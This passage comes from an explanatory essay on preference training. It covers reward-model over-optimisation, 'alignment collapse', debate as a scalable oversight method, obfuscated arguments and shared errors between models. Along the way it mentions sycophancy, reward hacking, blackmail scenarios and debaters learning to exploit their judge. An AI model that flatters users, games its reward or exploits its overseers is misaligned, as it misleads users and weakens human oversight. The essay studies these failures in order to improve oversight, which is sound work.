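r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

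I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the output y had slightly more weight in the refit. ḡ is the direction that would most increase the average score of the policy's outputs. The second term, which the paper calls parameter steering, therefore measures how much producing an output now would raise or lower future scores.

Standard training leaves this term out because it treats the reward model as fixed during each round. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. The next refit may correct those scores, but by then the policy has changed and can move to other outputs that the new reward model overrates. If the reward model is too simple to fit all of these outputs, correcting one error can bring back another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting loss of true value "alignment collapse".

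Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In its simplest form the correction is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where U is true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily retraining can change the score. It penalises overrated outputs and gives a bonus to underrated ones. Since U is normally unknown, a second version estimates the error from the latest refit. If an output's score fell between the last two versions of the reward model, the output was probably overrated and gets a penalty.

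The approximation is arguably safer than the exact term. A policy that fully anticipated the refit would benefit from anything that raised its future scores, deserved or not. The exact term can even reward an overrated output, if correcting that output's score would raise the scores of others. The approximation counts only an output's effect on its own score, so it always penalises overrated outputs.

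In a simulation with a known true value and a small neural network as the reward model, standard training first improved and then drifted away from the best policy over 4,000 rounds. The corrected version, which had access to the true values, came close to the optimum. Two simpler changes, using a larger reward model and keeping all the earlier training data, each largely eliminated the drift, but keeping only the latest 500 examples didn't reliably help. This suggests that the drift depends on a reward model that is too small or forgets too much.

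Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. Another model then compared the results on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
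| Correction estimated from refits, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The version with the larger gain can't be fairly compared with standard training, because it consulted the source of the true preferences about all eight answers before choosing one, whereas standard training used that source only to label the chosen answer. The second version had no such advantage, but its gain was modest (p = 0.029) and came from a single training run.

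The "true" preferences are also an odd substitute for a person's, because they came from a frozen Llama model that rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the wording. Higher truthfulness scores therefore don't show that the policy came closer to the goal that generated its labels. Some of the gain may reflect caution. In one published example, the version with access to true preferences responded that it had no information about a Gulf state that the standard model correctly identified as the United Arab Emirates.

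The theory assumes that fresh labels reflect true value, apart from random noise. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, each refit will reproduce the high scores, and neither version of the correction will penalise them. Foresighted policy optimisation addresses a reward model's failure to track changes in rater judgments, but it can't correct errors in the judgments themselves.

### Telling the causes apart

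A trained model may behave badly because it learned from raters' mistakes or because it exploited a reward model that predicted raters badly. It may also have learned the right behaviour on the training prompts but failed to carry it over to new situations, as Anthropic concluded about the blackmail scenarios. A developer can tell these causes apart by measuring the reward model's score, the approval of new raters and, on a sample, true value as judged by someone with more time or information.

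| Main cause | Reward model's score | Fresh raters' approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Reward model fits raters badly | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls |
| Poor generalisation by the policy | Rises on training prompts, not on new ones | Rises on training prompts, not on new ones | Rises on training prompts, not on new ones |

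Real failures can combine these patterns. The last row holds only if the reward model and the raters can still evaluate the new situations correctly. If they can't, a failure to generalise may look like one of the other two patterns.

More labels and a larger reward model reduced over-optimisation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where rater error was impossible. A larger reward model had a similar effect in the alignment-collapse simulation. If raters themselves prefer the wrong answer, the same changes will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

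The evidence on sycophancy covers more of the path from labels to behaviour than the other evidence does. Sharma's team found a preference for agreement in human judgements. Shapira and colleagues found it in reward models, then showed that optimisation shifts behaviour in the direction the reward model prefers. But the two teams used different datasets and models, and Shapira's team didn't examine the labels behind the public reward models, so some of the 30–40% could come from reward models fitting their labels poorly. The GPT-4o update resembles the case in the rater-error row, since users' ratings favoured a version that OpenAI later judged worse, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the measurements needed to tell whether rater error was the cause.

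Wen and colleagues measured approval by fresh raters alongside correctness, and their results match the first row. Their control run, trained on true correctness, also makes a fault in the optimiser unlikely. But they can't separate the effect of human weaknesses from that of the missing text. Chandna and colleagues restored the text but didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and it is unknown whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training.

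## Whether help for raters raises the limits

When raters prefer the wrong answer, a developer can try to improve their judgement with more time, better evidence or an AI system that points out flaws. Some help only makes labels cheaper or more consistent. Help raises the limit on what a policy can learn only if goals that used to produce the same labels now produce different ones.

Suppose one answer cites a real study and another an invented one, and raters can't tell which is which. They pick each answer half the time, whether the goal puts great weight on real citations or none, so no number of their labels is enough to tell these two goals apart. Now suppose an AI critic exposes the invented study in 10% of comparisons. If real citations matter, raters pick the answer with the real study 55% of the time. If they don't matter, raters still pick it 50% of the time. About 1,100 labels would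 then be enough to tell the two goals apart with a 5% chance of error.

The learner also needs to know in which direction the help shifts raters' choices. If the critic wrongly discredits the real study in another 15% of comparisons, raters pick it only 47.5% of the time when real citations matter. The labels still depend on the goal, but a learner that treats them as accurate will infer that people slightly prefer invented studies.

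More time helps raters when the evidence is on the screen and they know how to use it, but not when they have no way to look up a study they need to check. Using the attention model, Xing concludes that an oversight method adds value only insofar as it raises attention on the comparisons that matter, and leaves measuring the effects of time, information and AI assistance to future experiments.

### Debate

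The best-studied proposal for AI assistance is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each debater is trained to maximise its chance of winning.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of everything relevant to the two places, because each debater gains by raising the objection that matters most. After training, a developer can use the opening answers without running the debates.

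The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their theoretical case replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a judge can settle depends on what it gets to see:

| What the judge does | Formula for "the answer to q is yes" | Problems it can settle |
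|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks a proposed solution x | There is an x for which H(q, x) holds | NP |
| Checks a solution x and an objection y | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | There is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard result, every such problem can be written in the form shown in the last row. Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob the "for every" moves, so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. This gives the paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes optimal debate give the right answer.

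For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range far too large to search, and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that for any problem debate can decide, the number of times the judge queries the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

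The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about people. A verdict is still a single label and carries at most 1 bit, but debate can make that bit depend on facts the judge could never have found alone.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates a serious difficulty. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that, in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

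Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't say which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

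Debaters could avoid this by writing out every step in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the honest side can then win with limited computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version of a short AI computation can be too long for anyone to produce. The debaters then have to break the argument into parts and examine only some of them, which brings the problem back.

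Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution by changing Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

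Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability is and whether she named the direction of his error correctly. In the prime example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't locate the false one either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob is off by only 0.1 on those. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. So she earns very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

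The guarantee for an honest prover mainly requires that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

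Under these conditions, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of rounds. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can hold that prover's average close to this amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second guarantee holds even without stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is safer than accepting a false claim.

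For some arguments, the guarantee is weak and the bound on the estimator's computation is large. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the guaranteed payoff is about 0.004, on a scale where the last round alone is worth up to 1. With ρ = 10 it is 0.0001. The computation bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round, which is about a billion for ten claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have shown that obfuscation needn't defeat debate in principle, but much human reasoning may not split into a few stable parts.

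### Experiments with human and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 decisions by human judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant" model that had been told which answer to defend.

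| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

This is encouraging but modest evidence for debate. The judges began below 50% accuracy, so tossing a coin would also have improved their results on average. The percentages in the first row fit 53 correct answers out of 92, which is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help the judges, since accuracy in groups of people went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

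The results for AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, but the same arguments raised its accuracy when it was given the true belief. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models may therefore lose the benefit found with people.

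Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that people judge arguments by their prior beliefs. They suggested majority votes, better instructions and training for judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged with help from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right, and found that helping them was complicated.

Much of the earlier evidence depends on the debaters knowing things the judge doesn't. In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing them, each arguing for a different digit. The players couldn't lie about a pixel, so every move gave the judge real evidence. According to Carro and colleagues' review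 of the literature, debates about a text that only the debaters can read have also helped judges, but when debaters have no such advantage, judges haven't consistently done better with debate than when they answer the question directly.

Other work uses debate to produce training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it, which is close to how a critic would work in preference training. The paper cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method became less reliable as the system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters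 also learned to exploit the judge.

### Assistants that share the model's errors

A critic can't point out an invented study if it also mistakes the study for a real one. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same network for both debaters so that neither is stronger, but identical networks are also likely to miss the same errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured such blind spots by asking pairs of models to judge the same claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

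p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8%.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared acceptance of false claims. Across 15 open models, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one way of reading the models' internal states, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another reading, shared acceptance rose slightly. The formula explains why the effect is small. In the example, the same drop in correlation lowers joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate lowers them to 4.2%, so a more accurate critic helps more than one that is merely different.

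Agreement between models can therefore be poor evidence that they are right. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. Some of these errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. For example, a model that accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 must be wrong about one of them. But if both models accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and don't reveal the mistake. These experiments used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

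### Richer feedback

A developer can also collect response times along with each rater's choices. In the experiment with tilted bars, response times gave far more information than choices did about the size of a difference. They can distinguish close pairs from clearly different ones even when both get the same labels, as happens with raters who never make mistakes. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record these times already, so the data would cost little.

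Records of where raters look might help separate a default from a real preference. Suppose raters pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and look at A 0.4 seconds longer on average. If looking caused choosing at the rate seen with the tilted bars (0.91 per second), it would account for 0.36 of the 0.41, and A would have almost no real advantage. But raters may look longer at A because they already prefer it, in which case subtracting that 0.36 would remove a real preference. A developer could test whether looking causes choosing by varying which answer appears first or stays on the screen longer.

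Confidence ratings are simpler to collect. When Carro and colleagues kept only post-debate judgements with a confidence rating of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Filtering this way helps a developer decide which labels to trust, but it can also remove whole subjects on which careful raters are rightly unsure.

Written reasons can distinguish between goals that would lead to the same choices. Suppose raters often prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. "I liked how sure it sounded" suggests that they value confidence, which supports rewarding the confident answer. "I thought it was right" suggests that they value accuracy and made a mistake, which supports rewarding the correct one. A reason that names one of eight equally likely considerations can add as many as 3 bits to the 1 bit from a label. But raters can't report a flaw they never noticed,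 and the learner has to assume that they know why they chose as they did.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Active learning uses earlier labels to choose each new comparison, which can save raters a lot of work. Suppose the goal is one of 1,024 trade-offs between brevity and detail, arranged in order, and a rater can say without error whether the right one lies above or below any point. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining range each time finds the goal in ten questions, while asking about random points from the whole range takes about 1,500 on average.

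Choosing comparisons helps a learner find out about the goal only if the raters' answers depend on the goal. Suppose raters ignore whether citations are real in every comparison the learner could show them. Their first label then has the same distribution whether or not real citations matter to the goal. The learner uses that label to choose the second comparison, so the second comparison and its label also have the same distribution in both cases. The same argument applies to every later comparison.

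Xing's version of Fano's inequality covers this case. It limits what the labels can reveal to a sum with one term per label, the largest KL divergence between that label's distributions under any two goals. With zero attention every term is zero, so for 1,024 equally likely goals the chance of error is at least 90% after any number of questions, however cleverly the learner chooses them. (It is really 99.9%, because the learner can only guess.)

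Choosing which comparisons raters judge can get around a blind spot if another comparison makes the same issue visible, as the program with an obvious security flaw did for the hidden flaw. A developer who suspects that raters are missing something should look for comparisons that expose it, or change what raters see. Choosing comparisons only because raters split evenly on them may select more pairs that nobody can judge.

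### When approval doesn't show correctness

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply these concerns to a plan to have AI agents do much of AI safety research. Many of the tasks are what they call hard-to-supervise and fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned about a highly capable model from an experiment on a much less capable, small one.

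Human approval doesn't show that such work is correct. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the finished research can look convincing even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In many fields later results expose such errors, but here the later result might be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward:

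- **Generalisation.** Train agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill to carry over. The developer can't confirm that it has carried over without some way to judge the hard task, or a theory good enough to predict the result.
- **Better oversight.** Use a method such as debate to break the hard task into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, and the answers have to be put back together.

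Recombining answers is difficult when they share assumptions. Suppose ten studies would all come out favourable if a model were safe, and each would do so half the time if it weren't. Starting from even odds, ten favourable results leave a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on a mistaken assumption that would make them favourable whether or not the model is safe. The same ten results then leave about a 9% chance that it is unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle such correlations well. Irving, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the original debate proposal.

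This argument is a strong reason not to rely on approval alone, but a weaker reason to expect assistance to fail. Breaking up a task helps whenever people can judge its parts more accurately than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that is true of alignment research.

Christiano, another author of the debate proposal, is more hopeful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends his early work on preference training as a step towards methods that give people more help. Debate and similar proposals also have to learn a reward from an expensive overseer, so they "build directly on RLHF". He agrees that it is hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and he doesn't think every improvement to preference training makes AI safer. In the comments, he admits that he expected debate to start working on much smaller models than it did, and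 that he was wrong by about a factor of 100.

The other main reason for optimism is that judging is often easier than doing. A person who couldn't program a backflip could recognise one, and an amateur can see who won a game of Go without understanding the moves. Debate extends this advantage because the human only has to judge one disputed step. The advantage disappears when a flaw is harder to see than to create, as with an invented citation or an obfuscated argument.

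Researchers also disagree about what assistance should be compared with. Some regard training on unaided human feedback as a naive baseline that hardly anyone proposes for very capable systems, so they think its failures are weak evidence against preference training in general. But much of the theory of preference learning describes training on unaided feedback, and a developer needs evidence that assistance works before setting that theory aside.

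The choice of baseline also affects the experiments. Carro and colleagues use the consultant to represent the signal from RLHF, but the consultant defends an assigned answer, which is false half the time. A rater in preference training usually compares two answers, and each may expose a weakness in the other, which is a little like the opening of a debate. Judges who see both answers without argument would be a fairer comparison, and debate's results against that baseline are less consistent.

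### What assistance cannot supply

All of these methods improve the rater's view of the facts, but they can't provide a standard of value that the rater lacks. If the debaters' arguments contain no information about the goal, a verdict depends on the goal only through the judge's answers to questions. When the judge would answer every question the same way under two goals, the verdicts have the same distribution under both, regardless of how long the debate is or how strong the debaters are. The two-world bound therefore applies to these verdicts as it does to ordinary labels.

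Suppose an assistant must choose between comforting a grieving user and correcting a small factual mistake. Debaters could establish that the correction would upset the user and that the mistake will cause some inconvenience next week, but the judge still has to decide how much each matters. If the judge has no settled view, the more persuasive debater may win, and collecting more verdicts would then only measure persuasiveness more precisely. Irving and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral views. They suggest starting with subjects where people's unaided answers are known to be biased, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

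Training on large amounts of human writing might give debaters information about people's considered values that a particular judge has never thought about. Their arguments could then give the judge new information about the goal. But that information would come from the people who wrote the text, and the judge would need some way to tell it apart from a skilful argument for the other side.
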